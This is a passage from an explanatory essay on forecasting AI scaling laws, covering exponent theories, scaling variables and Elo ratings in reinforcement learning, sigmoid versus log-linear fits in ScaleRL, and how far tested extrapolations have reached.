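For a collection of simple stories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76 = 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the curves of transformers that the team trained, without any parameters being fitted to those curves. The theory assumes that the learner quickly makes good use of the context it can detect, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect that shallow networks won't. Their tests also only reached usable contexts of a few tens of tokens.

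Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that the exponents come from the network and that the data mainly change the prefactors. Language models use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident, softmax makes the training corrections weaker, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Liu and Gore also argue that the loss falls in inverse proportion to width, because a wider network has more room to keep concepts apart, and in inverse proportion to depth, because errors average out across similar layers. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so when width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

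The original and corrected Chinchilla exponents for data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports an exponent of one third in toy models with no power law in the data. However, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) limits the claim to an intermediate stage of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the data may set the exponent early in training, when predictions are spread over many tokens, and that softmax may set it later.

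Barkeshli and colleagues kept the learner similar and changed the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,192 randomly linked points. The network contains no power laws, but the loss still followed one. As they made artificial text more like real language, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 to 0.50, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The learner also mattered. On real text, the model-size exponent was about 0.5 instead of 0.35 in runs that used a different rule for adjusting the training settings to the network's width, although the prompt length and batch size also differed.

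The exponents therefore seem to depend on both the data and the learner, so copying one to a new paradigm would be unsafe even if the data were the same. Diffusion and autoregressive language models have similar exponents, but they shared their data and much of their machinery, including softmax, so the similarity doesn't show whether data alone sets the exponent. The distinction between data and learner is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a system helps generate its own data by acting. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of positions in games played by AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, also follow a power law.

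### What a smooth curve seems to need

None of the conditions suggested by these theories strictly requires a neural network. In the random-walk task, a program could count how often each point follows another. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the program's excess loss would fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1, without any gradient descent.

For the curve to be smooth, performance has to be an average over many parts, so that no single success or failure dominates it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that sorting a language model's errors into groups reveals sudden improvements that don't show up in the average.

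The parts should also vary widely in difficulty or frequency, with a long tail of rare or difficult ones. The random-walk results show that a power law can arise without such a tail, as noise gradually averages out. But if the model learns each part abruptly and all the parts are equally hard, it will learn them all at the same time.

Finally, adding more of some resource has to keep improving performance. More parameters stop helping if the data run out, and more depth helps little if one layer can already do the task.

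A toy example shows how one part can hold back all the others. Suppose a system learns a skill once it has seen 100 examples of it, and the kth most common skill appears with frequency proportional to 1/k². Every answer also requires one shared component, which the system can learn only by seeing 100 examples of a type that makes up 1 in 50,000 training examples.

| Training examples | Errors with separate skills | Errors with a shared bottleneck |
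|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1 million | 0.78% | 100% |
| 10 million | 0.25% | 0.25% |

With separate skills, each tenfold increase in data cuts errors by about two thirds, and three small runs are enough to predict the fourth. With the bottleneck, the system learns the same skills at the same rate but fails every question until it has seen about 5 million examples. Its error rate then drops straight to the curve it would have followed without the bottleneck.

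Something similar happens in real networks. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn useful internal features while their performance stays poor, then suddenly master the whole task. A forecaster who saw only the first three rows of the bottleneck column could not tell such a system from one that will never work.

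## What to measure when there is no pretraining loss

Theories of smooth scaling mostly concern a loss averaged over many predictions. Reinforcement learning has no such loss, so a forecaster has to choose a scaling variable for the horizontal axis and a performance measure for the vertical one. A poor choice of either can hide a regular trend or combine two trends that later diverge.

### Choosing the scaling variable

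Training compute is the obvious thing to measure, because developers pay for it in every paradigm. But the usual rule for estimating it, six operations per parameter per token, holds only for dense language models. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses about ten operations per parameter per training example for value-based agents, which learn to estimate the future reward of each action. AlphaZero agents spend nearly all their compute on self-play, so counting only the training updates would miss almost all of it. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) counts only self-play, because its agents made about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass.

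Counting parameters can mislead too. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, scaled some game-playing networks by width and others by depth. For the same compute, the best deep network seemed to be much smaller than the best wide one, mostly because they had left a final layer out of the parameter count for the deep networks. That layer would have held 16 to 90 percent of the parameters but used at most 2 percent of the FLOP. The two trends came much closer together when they measured size in FLOP per forward pass.

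Another option is to count experience, which in a game comes in frames, one for each step the agent observes. But an agent can get more out of each frame by making more updates on it. Rybkin and colleagues found that the number of frames needed to reach a given score falls towards a minimum as updates per frame increase:

D = D_min + (k/σ)^a

Here D is the number of frames, σ is the number of updates per frame, and D_min, k and a are fitted constants. Raising σ reduces the number of frames needed but generally increases the compute. If a researcher raised σ halfway through a series of experiments, a plot against frames alone would show a sudden improvement in learning. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds model size to this trade-off. Extra updates must happen in sequence, so they lengthen the run, but they need little extra memory.

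GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the running time, are easy to record, but they depend on both how efficiently the model learns and how efficiently the system uses its chips. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to language models' pass rates during reinforcement learning, with compute measured in GPU-hours. Some of their chips generated answers while others updated the model. Coordinating the two groups better reduced idle time, and the fitted curve rose faster towards almost the same ceiling. Part of that gain would presumably disappear if compute were measured in FLOPs, because idle chips don't add any.

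For the same kind of training, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, counted sampled attempts, which are the answers the model generates. They preferred attempts to tokens because nobody can reliably predict how long the answers will become. The total is the number of problems per batch, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. How the total is divided among these factors affects the result. With few attempts per problem, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, while with more, it improved slowly at first but for longer. On the easier problems, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget until it reached 512, and even 2,048 did no better. A forecaster who always used 8 attempts per problem would see an early plateau and could mistake it for the limit of the method.

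Reasoning models add another variable, the number of tokens they generate while working on a question. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts published by OpenAI to compare the effects of training compute and inference compute. Raising the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times more inference compute, but would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The score therefore rises by roughly 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and 15 for each tenfold increase in training compute.

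Suppose that a new model gets ten times its predecessor's reinforcement learning compute and thinks for about three times as long, and that each change adds about 15 points, raising the score from 20 to about 50. Someone who plots the score against training compute alone will credit training with all 30 points and expect a score of about 80 after the next tenfold increase. If thinking time then stays the same, the model will reach only about 65.

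The research group Epoch AI objected in its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, so the figure of 15 points is rough. But the same trade-off appears in a much simpler setting. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search during play. Neumann and Gros found that the relationship between network size and playing strength also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Strength rose steadily with network size when every agent could search the same number of moves. With equal compute per move, larger networks had to search less, and strength rose more slowly and stopped rising for the largest ones.

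### Why game scores jump

In Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues point out that an average score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but 15 or 20 takes little more skill than that. The average therefore rises unevenly even if the agent's skill improves steadily. A 100-point bonus would make the rise much more uneven without changing what the agents can do.

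Rybkin and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a target score and asking how much data and compute an agent needs to reach it. They fitted the best number of updates per frame at smaller budgets and successfully predicted it for the two largest, which they had held out. This prediction helps set up a large run, but it does not forecast the run's score.

It may also be possible to keep the raw score and fit a more flexible curve. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an accurate extrapolation of Hilton and colleagues' Starpilot results, with frames as a scaling variable, so a jumpy score does not rule out a forecast. But a flexible curve can predict a jump only if the data already show some sign of it, and a bonus that none of the small agents has ever earned has no effect on their scores.

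### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance, which is the least compute that a model of any size in the same family would need to reach the same score. Suppose the best average score is 8 with 10^15 FLOP, 17 with 10^16 and 19 with 10^17. An agent that scores 17 has an intrinsic performance of 10^16 FLOP, even if it used three times as much compute because its size was badly chosen.

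With this measure, the uneven learning curves became regular. Across several games and a simple digit-labelling task, intrinsic performance I approximately followed the law

I^−β = (N_c/N)^α + (E_c/E)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. It resembles the Chinchilla formula without a floor, and it also implies that the best model size grows as a power of compute. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for three simple video games, including Starpilot, and about 0.76 for a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2. These values are uncertain, partly because the team took snapshots from single runs instead of planning a separate learning-rate schedule for each budget.

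The prefactors differed far more than the exponents. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times more training to be compute-efficient on Dota 2 than on digit labelling. One likely reason is the delay between an action and its reward. Hilton and colleagues tested this in the digit task by making the agent spread credit for each reward over a longer period of past actions. The number of interactions needed to reach 99 percent accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of that period. A forecaster who knows the exponent from one environment could therefore still misjudge the compute needed in another by orders of magnitude.

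Using intrinsic performance to forecast performance is circular. In the example above, the forecaster wants to know what score an agent trained with 10^18 FLOP will reach. The best such agent has an intrinsic performance of 10^18 by definition, whether its score is 20 or 200. Forecasters can use the measure to decide how to divide a budget between model size and experience, or to predict how a larger model would learn within the range of scores already seen. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be used to extrapolate to unseen levels of performance.

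### Measures that already scale smoothly

Some environments do have a meaningful measure that improves smoothly with compute. In CoinRun, an agent either collects a coin at the end of the level or fails. Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes was roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.40 in the easy version and −0.48 in the hard one. In the easy version, ten times the compute therefore divides the ratio by about 2.5. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a ratio of 1/9, so its success rate should rise to about 96 percent with ten times the compute and about 98 percent with a hundred times.

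The pass rate of a reasoning model is a similar measure, but whether it rises or falls can depend on how a pass is defined. Cheng and colleagues compared the share of problems on which at least one of four answers was right with the share on which all four were right. On easy problems, getting all four right took more attempts per problem during training than getting at least one right. On hard problems, it took fewer. For problems that the original model had failed all 128 times, more attempts in training raised the share with at least one right answer but lowered the average pass rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts of pass rates at twice the fitted compute were reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning.

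### Elo ratings

In a game between two players, there is no need to rely on the designer's points, because the players' results against each other measure their skill. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected result. If player A has a rating Δ points higher than player B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

An Elo rating measures playing strength on a logarithmic scale. A player's strength is 10^(rating/400), and A's odds of beating B are A's strength divided by B's. A lead of 100 points therefore gives a 64 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. If ratings rise by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength follows a power law in compute with exponent c/400.

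Jones found such a line in Hex, where strength rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of 1.25. An agent with twice its opponent's compute should then win about 70 percent of the time, which Jones rounds to two thirds. The player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Neumann and Gros got a lower exponent of 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, or 220 points per tenfold increase. They argue that earlier game research overlooked scaling laws because a power law in strength appears as a straight line when plotted in Elo.

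AlphaZero has a loss, since its network predicts who will win from each position, but that loss was a poor guide to strength. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents on positions from random games, taking the correct answers from a program that plays perfectly. The error hardly changed with network size, and rose again for the larger networks, even though those networks played better. In the later *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, they ranked positions by how often each occurred in play, and larger networks had clearly lower errors on those positions. A loss can therefore seem useless only because the test positions differ from those the agent meets in play.

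Jones also used Elo to extrapolate to harder problems. Adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and curves fitted to small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones. This suggests that a forecaster could shrink the problem as well as the model, at least if the problem has an adjustable size, as Hex does.

### The DeepMind study of two single-player games

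In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a team at Google DeepMind simulated contests to compute Elo ratings for agents in Starpilot and Craftax, which are single-player games. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game and had every agent play them alone. For each pair of agents, the higher score on an instance counted as a win and equal scores as a draw. The team then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, with an agent that moved at random fixed at zero. Because only the order of the two scores matters, squaring every score would leave the ratings unchanged.

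The team used an actor-critic agent, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. They searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes at small budgets and fitted power laws to them. Using data up to 10^16 FLOP, they forecast the settings for 10^17 FLOP. The forecast settings scored almost as well as the best found by search, averaging 32.0 against 32.3 in Starpilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

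They then fitted curves for the best model size and Elo rating using sweeps between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, and tested the forecasts at 10^18. The forecast model size was 31 percent too large in Starpilot and 3 percent too large in Craftax, but models of those sizes scored only 8 and 25 Elo points below the best, respectively. Finally, they trained one configuration in each game with 10^19 FLOP, 100 times the most compute used in the fits.

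| Game | Training compute | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10^18 FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| Starpilot | 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 10^19 FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

The last column shows how far from 50 percent the forecast agent's expected win rate against the actual agent would be. An error of 11 percentage points, which corresponds to 80 rating points, is significant because the fitted lines rise by only 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. A forecast 80 rating points too high is equivalent to overstating the available compute by a factor of 2.2 in Starpilot and 2.3 in Craftax.

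The Craftax line may also be starting to flatten. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, agents with the forecast model size gained about 123 rating points, just over half of what the line implies. In Starpilot they gained 210 points, much closer to the expected 241. Only one configuration was tested at 10^19 FLOP, so it is hard to tell whether progress in Craftax was slowing or the settings were no longer the best.

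Forecasts of average game score were much less accurate than forecasts of Elo. In Starpilot, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the average scores well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, the line did not fit even the small runs, and its error at 10^18 FLOP was very large. This is good evidence that Elo is easier to forecast with a straight line. Game scores may still be predictable with a more flexible curve, which the team did not try.

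The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0 percent on the game's standard benchmark; the best previously published result was 20.6 percent. It trained on 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. The DeepMind team wanted the best result for a given amount of compute and let the agent use as much experience as that required. A curve from such runs would be far too optimistic for a robot that must gather its experience in the real world.

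### How a smaller model overtook a larger one

In Craftax, the results at low compute included a reversal of the overall trend. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller did better at 3×10^14, and the larger did better again at 10^15. Someone with data from only the first two budgets would have concluded that the best model size shrinks as compute grows.

The researchers think the cause is a rule of the game. On most levels, an agent must defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is already open, so fighting earns rewards but isn't necessary. Fighting is also easier to learn than reaching the door, which lies in the middle of a mountain. The agents therefore learned to fight first. Later they learned to enter the dungeon behind the door, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting.

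An agent that adds a skill needs more capacity, but one that swaps an old skill for a new one can reuse the capacity it has. During the swap, the smaller model had the advantage because it used less compute per frame and could train on more frames with the same total compute. This explanation is a conjecture, but the agents' records support it. Up to 10^14 FLOP, they rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting, while at 3×10^14 they entered the dungeon and avoided fights.

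The researchers connect this to an effect that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described. Because the agent generates its own data, one source of reward can crowd out another. The agent may then learn one thing at a time and pass through a series of plateaus, even when learning several things at once would be faster.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* describes a more dangerous reversal, because it occurs among the largest networks, where a forecast from small networks alone would miss it. In the board games Oware and Checkers, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros first suspected the way their program encoded the Oware board. They later attributed the fall to late positions that recur often because both games end with few pieces left. The largest Oware networks got better at these positions, which matter little,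 and lost what they had learned about openings. Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the game itself did not impose the limit.

The DeepMind researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not hold across all reinforcement learning environments. They tested only one algorithm in two games, and the Craftax reversal came from how that algorithm responded to Craftax's rules, so another algorithm might not show it. In reinforcement learning, a forecaster may therefore need a new fit for each combination of algorithm and environment, which makes it less likely that each new paradigm will have a single scaling law.

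### What an Elo forecast leaves out

A player's Elo rating depends on which opponents are in the league. If all the players share the same few strategies, their ratings may not predict how they would do against outsiders. Neumann and Gros checked for this by rating their Connect Four agents only against a perfect-play program weakened to varying degrees, and got almost the same exponent. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this fails, the ratings don't predict who will win.

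Even without these problems, a rating only compares agents with each other. Ratings from different games can't show whether the best Craftax agent, rated 2,186, is more capable than the best Starpilot agent, rated 1,312, because each game's agents were rated separately. Within Craftax, a forecast that next year's agent will be 100 points stronger means it should outscore this year's agent in about 64 percent of contests. The rating would be the same whether it did so by defeating one more enemy each time or by reaching a level that no earlier agent had reached. In Hex, Jones could measure how far each agent was from perfect play, because a program already played perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, but the DeepMind ratings have only the random player as a fixed point.

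## Choosing the curve and how far it can be extended

After a forecaster chooses a scaling variable and a performance measure, the small runs can be plotted on a graph, and several kinds of curve will usually pass close to all the points. The choice of curve makes little difference to predictions near those points, but it can matter more than anything else in the forecast when predicting far beyond them.

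### The candidate curves

| Curve | Formula | At very high compute |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = a·C^b | Falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | y = a·C^b + c | Levels off at c |
| Log-linear | R = R₀ + k·log(C/C_ref) | Rises without limit |
| Sigmoid | R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) | Levels off at A |
| Broken power law, one bend | y = c + a·C^(−s₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−s₁·f) | Usually levels off at c |

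C is compute, though the same formulas work for data or model size. In the power laws, y is a loss or an error rate and b is negative, so y falls as compute grows. R is a score where higher is better, such as a pass rate or an Elo rating.

A plain power law suits a loss or error rate that is still far above its floor. Leaving out a floor that exists makes the predicted loss too low at large scale, as happened to Wang and colleagues. Adding a floor to the curve fixes this only if some of the runs come close enough to the floor to estimate it well.

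A log-linear curve is a straight line when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute. It suits Elo ratings, for which a straight line means that playing strength follows a power law in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength has no upper limit in a game without draws, since a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent can in principle keep rising, so the line can hold over a wide range. A pass rate can follow such a line only temporarily, because the line would eventually cross 100 percent.

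The sigmoid suits scores with a ceiling. It starts at R₀, the score before training, and approaches the ceiling A. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses sigmoids for the benchmark scores developers can expect after further training, given a model's pretraining compute. It reports a calibration error of 2.2 percent on data unlike those used in the fit.

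Parts of a sigmoid look like the simpler curves. At high compute it is close to A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B, which is a power law approaching a ceiling. Around the midpoint it is almost a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If all of a forecaster's runs lie near the midpoint, a line will therefore fit about as well as a sigmoid, and almost any ceiling will be compatible with the data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a line, derived as an approximation to the sigmoid, because most of its runs ended before the score levelled off.

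### Curves with bends

On ordinary axes, a power law drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly. It cannot describe results that start flat and then drop, or that get worse before they get better, and real systems sometimes produce both patterns. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws smoothly. In the one-bend version in the table, the slope on logarithmic axes is −s₀ before the bend and −(s₀ + s₁) after it. The bend lies at d, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further bend adds three constants.

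Suppose a system's error stays near 100 percent up to a sharp bend at 1,000 training examples and then falls with a slope of −0.5. The error will be 50 percent at 4,000 examples and 10 percent at 100,000. Someone who has trained the system on at most 500 examples sees a flat line, as in the earlier example of a shared bottleneck.

Caballero and colleagues compared formulas by fitting them to existing results with the largest scales left out. Their own formula extrapolated most accurately on 69 percent of the image tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, while the next best formula did so on 14 and 10 percent. The extra flexibility of their formula sometimes made its predictions worse. On one image-labelling task, its typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.19, against 0.08 for a plain power law.

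The successor formula in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* lets model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate vary at once. It extrapolated best on 61 percent of image tasks and 89 percent of language tasks. The formulas it was compared with included three simplified versions of it that can in principle produce all the same shapes. These did worse, so flexibility alone cannot explain the result. The full formula also has useful constraints built in. For example, when one resource is scarce, that resource alone limits performance.

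Neither formula can predict a bend from runs far away from it. When Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, the curve bent at about 415 training examples, but they could forecast the rest accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. Noise is only part of the reason. Even when the later study simulated a task without noise, the fitted points had to lie close enough to a bend for the formula to predict what came after it. More small runs therefore can't replace runs near the bend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that extrapolations from such flexible formulas are inherently uncertain, which is a reason to forecast a range of curves instead of a single one.

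### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large systematic study of which curve suits reasoning training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They set aside 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model wrote 16 answers to each. They fitted a sigmoid to the pass rate, which is the share of these answers that were correct. They then combined the design choices that did best into a training recipe called ScaleRL.

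The fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, about one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate climbs quickly early on and does not yet follow the sigmoid. This cut-off is a rule of thumb, but changing it made little difference in stable runs. For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5 percent whether the fit began at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

The type of curve made a large difference to the forecast. The longest run levelled off at a pass rate of about 65 percent, very close to the forecast from a sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run. A power law approaching a ceiling, fitted to the same data, put the ceiling at 100 percent, or at 74 percent when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to the late part of the run, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

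The team tested the sigmoid by training for longer. They extended the longest run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model from 16,000 to 45,000, and a series of smaller runs from 8,000 to 16,000. The results stayed close to the curves throughout.

These tests were easier than they may seem, because the runs had already made most of their gains. For the longest run, where B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours, the formula gives 93 percent of the total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent by 100,000. The pass rate could rise by at most about 3 percentage points in the second half. The other two tests started from about 90 percent of the total gain. Forecasting the ceiling at 5,000 GPU-hours would have been much harder, because the longest run had made only 21 percent of its gain by then.

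Each forecast also predicted the rest of a run from its beginning, but an early warning would require predicting a separate, much larger run.

The curves were also useful for comparing recipes, because the recipe that led at low compute often did not win at high compute. With answers of up to about 14,000 tokens, the ceiling was 61 percent and half of the total gain took about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose to 64.5 percent, but half of the gain took about 11,300 GPU-hours. After 5,000 GPU-hours the short-answer recipe had made 79 percent of its gain and the long-answer recipe only 18 percent, so comparing scores at that point would have favoured the recipe with the lower ceiling. The 3.5-point difference between the two ceilings is probably real, since repeating the same recipe three times moved the fitted ceiling by less than 2 points. Larger batches showed the same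 pattern as longer answers.

A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to the recipe used, and a better recipe can raise it. In an early version of the setup, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Rounding error had kept the earlier ceiling below what reasoning training could reach.

Some recipes broke down before they reached any ceiling. One based on the method published by the Chinese company DeepSeek became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the model's answers more often ran past the length limit. A sigmoid with A above R₀ can only rise, so it cannot represent a collapse. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also fits sigmoids, and for runs that collapsed it uses the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. This is a reasonable way to compare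 methods, but the ceiling is then a score already observed, not a forecast.

### Two curves through the same points

A small example shows how little the fitted range can reveal about the choice of curve. Take a sigmoid and a line for the pass rate, with compute C in arbitrary units:

Sigmoid: R = 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 1/C)

Line: R = 0.4 + 0.0667·log₂(C)

| Compute C | Sigmoid | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
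| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 62.1% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 84.3% |

Suppose the largest run in the fit has C = 2. Between C = 0.5 and C = 2, the curves never differ by more than about 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions and one answer to each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could not distinguish them. It would still struggle at C = 4, twice the largest budget in the fit. At C = 10 the gap is almost 6 points, and a single run would probably be enough to distinguish the curves, but that run would be five times as large as any in the fit. At C = 100, the sigmoid predicts that the system fails two questions in five, while the line predicts that it fails fewer than one in six. The line reaches 100 percent at C = 512 and is certainly wrong beyond that, but the sigmoid could still be wrong at C = 100, since the true curve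 could level off at 90 percent.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes almost the same situation in real models. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a sigmoid and a line to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the total GPU-hours were nearly twice those used for the fit. Within the fitted range, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Across five benchmarks and two runs, the sigmoid fitted slightly better in seven cases and the line in three.

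After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, but the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Using a simplified model of how training shifts a system towards better problem-solving strategies, the researchers also showed that both curves should be good approximations over a limited range. A good fit within that range is therefore no evidence for one over the other.

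The fitted ceilings were even less certain. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid for the model trained on mathematics and code had a ceiling of 48.5 percent when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, and 38.0 percent when they counted training steps. Both curves fitted the same scores reasonably well. For the mathematics-only model, the fitted ceiling on this benchmark was 100 percent, the highest value allowed.

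The forecasts were less reliable in coding and planning than in mathematics. The difficulty may lie in predicting how well a skill transfers to problems unlike those in training, rather than in coding itself. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, both pass rates followed their extrapolated curves, but the test problems came from the same collections as the training problems. The later study used separate benchmarks, and neither of its training sets included planning. Even in mathematics, Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

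### How far forecasts have reached

The extrapolation factors that researchers have tested vary enormously between paradigms.

| Paradigm | Forecast | Measure | Extrapolation factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language pretraining | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Loss | At least 10,000 | Very close |
| Language pretraining | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Pass rate in programming | At least 1,000 | Mostly close |
| Language pretraining | Marin | Loss | 300 | Within 0.2% |
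| Image diffusion | Liang and colleagues | Loss | Over 150 | Close |
| Particle physics models | *Predict before you train* | Loss | Up to 113 | 0.26% average error |
| Diffusion language models | von Rütte and colleagues | Loss | Up to 50 | Close |
| Reinforcement learning in games | *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Elo | 100 | About 80 points too high |
| Reasoning training, mixture-of-experts | Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate | 2.8 | Close |
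| Reasoning training, dense | Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate | 2 | Close |
| Reasoning training, dense | *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Benchmark scores | Nearly 2 | Good in mathematics, mixed elsewhere |

A forecast might hold further than anyone has tested it. The factors also don't all measure the same thing, since the reasoning forecasts extend a single run and the others predict separate ones, but the gap between 2.8 and 100 or more is still large. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3, which is a bigger increase than a method tested to a factor of 2.8 has been shown to cover.

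### Why the reach is short in reasoning training

Part of the explanation is that the field is young. Until recently, many recipes were too unstable for a long test. The baseline that Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so there was nothing beyond that point to predict. Long runs are also expensive, and the team spent most of its budget comparing recipes. The DeepMind game forecasts extended by a factor of 100 with moderate error, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Researchers could train a similar series of separate runs for reasoning, though this would be expensive.

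But the pass rate itself limits how far a curve can usefully be extended, and more experience will not change that. On a sigmoid, going from 10 to 90 percent of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times the compute. The longest run had a B of 1.70, which gives a factor of about 13. Across the ScaleRL runs with published constants, B ranged from 1.09 to 2.44, so the factor ranged from about 56 down to 6. Nearly all of a 1,000-fold extrapolation therefore lies on the flat part of the curve, where the forecast is just the ceiling. Loss in language pretraining changes far more slowly. With an exponent of −0.062 and no floor, 10,000 times the compute lowers it by about 43 percent, so it is still falling throughout the range being forecast.

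The GPT-4 forecast shows that a pass rate can sometimes be predicted over a factor of 1,000 in compute, even though it has a ceiling. Extrapolation is harder in reasoning training because the pass rate rises so steeply. A forecaster could switch to harder problems once the model has nearly mastered the current ones, but the harder set will have its own midpoint and ceiling, and small runs may solve too few of its problems to estimate either. Each fitted curve also holds for only one base model, so a developer who starts from a stronger one needs to fit a new curve.

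Tested extrapolation factors in reasoning training will therefore probably grow well beyond 2.8 as researchers train proper series of runs, but they probably won't approach 10,000 for pass rates on a fixed set of problems. Extrapolating further would require a measure that keeps changing over many orders of magnitude of compute, as loss does in pretraining and Elo does in some games. For now, a forecast of reasoning training at ten or a hundred times the fitted compute depends mainly on which curve the forecaster chose.

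## What makes small runs reliable or misleading

A forecast that uses the right type of curve can still be wrong if the small runs were badly trained or measured. This happened in the field's best-known forecasting error, where the small runs lay almost perfectly on a straight line with the wrong slope.

### The Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute

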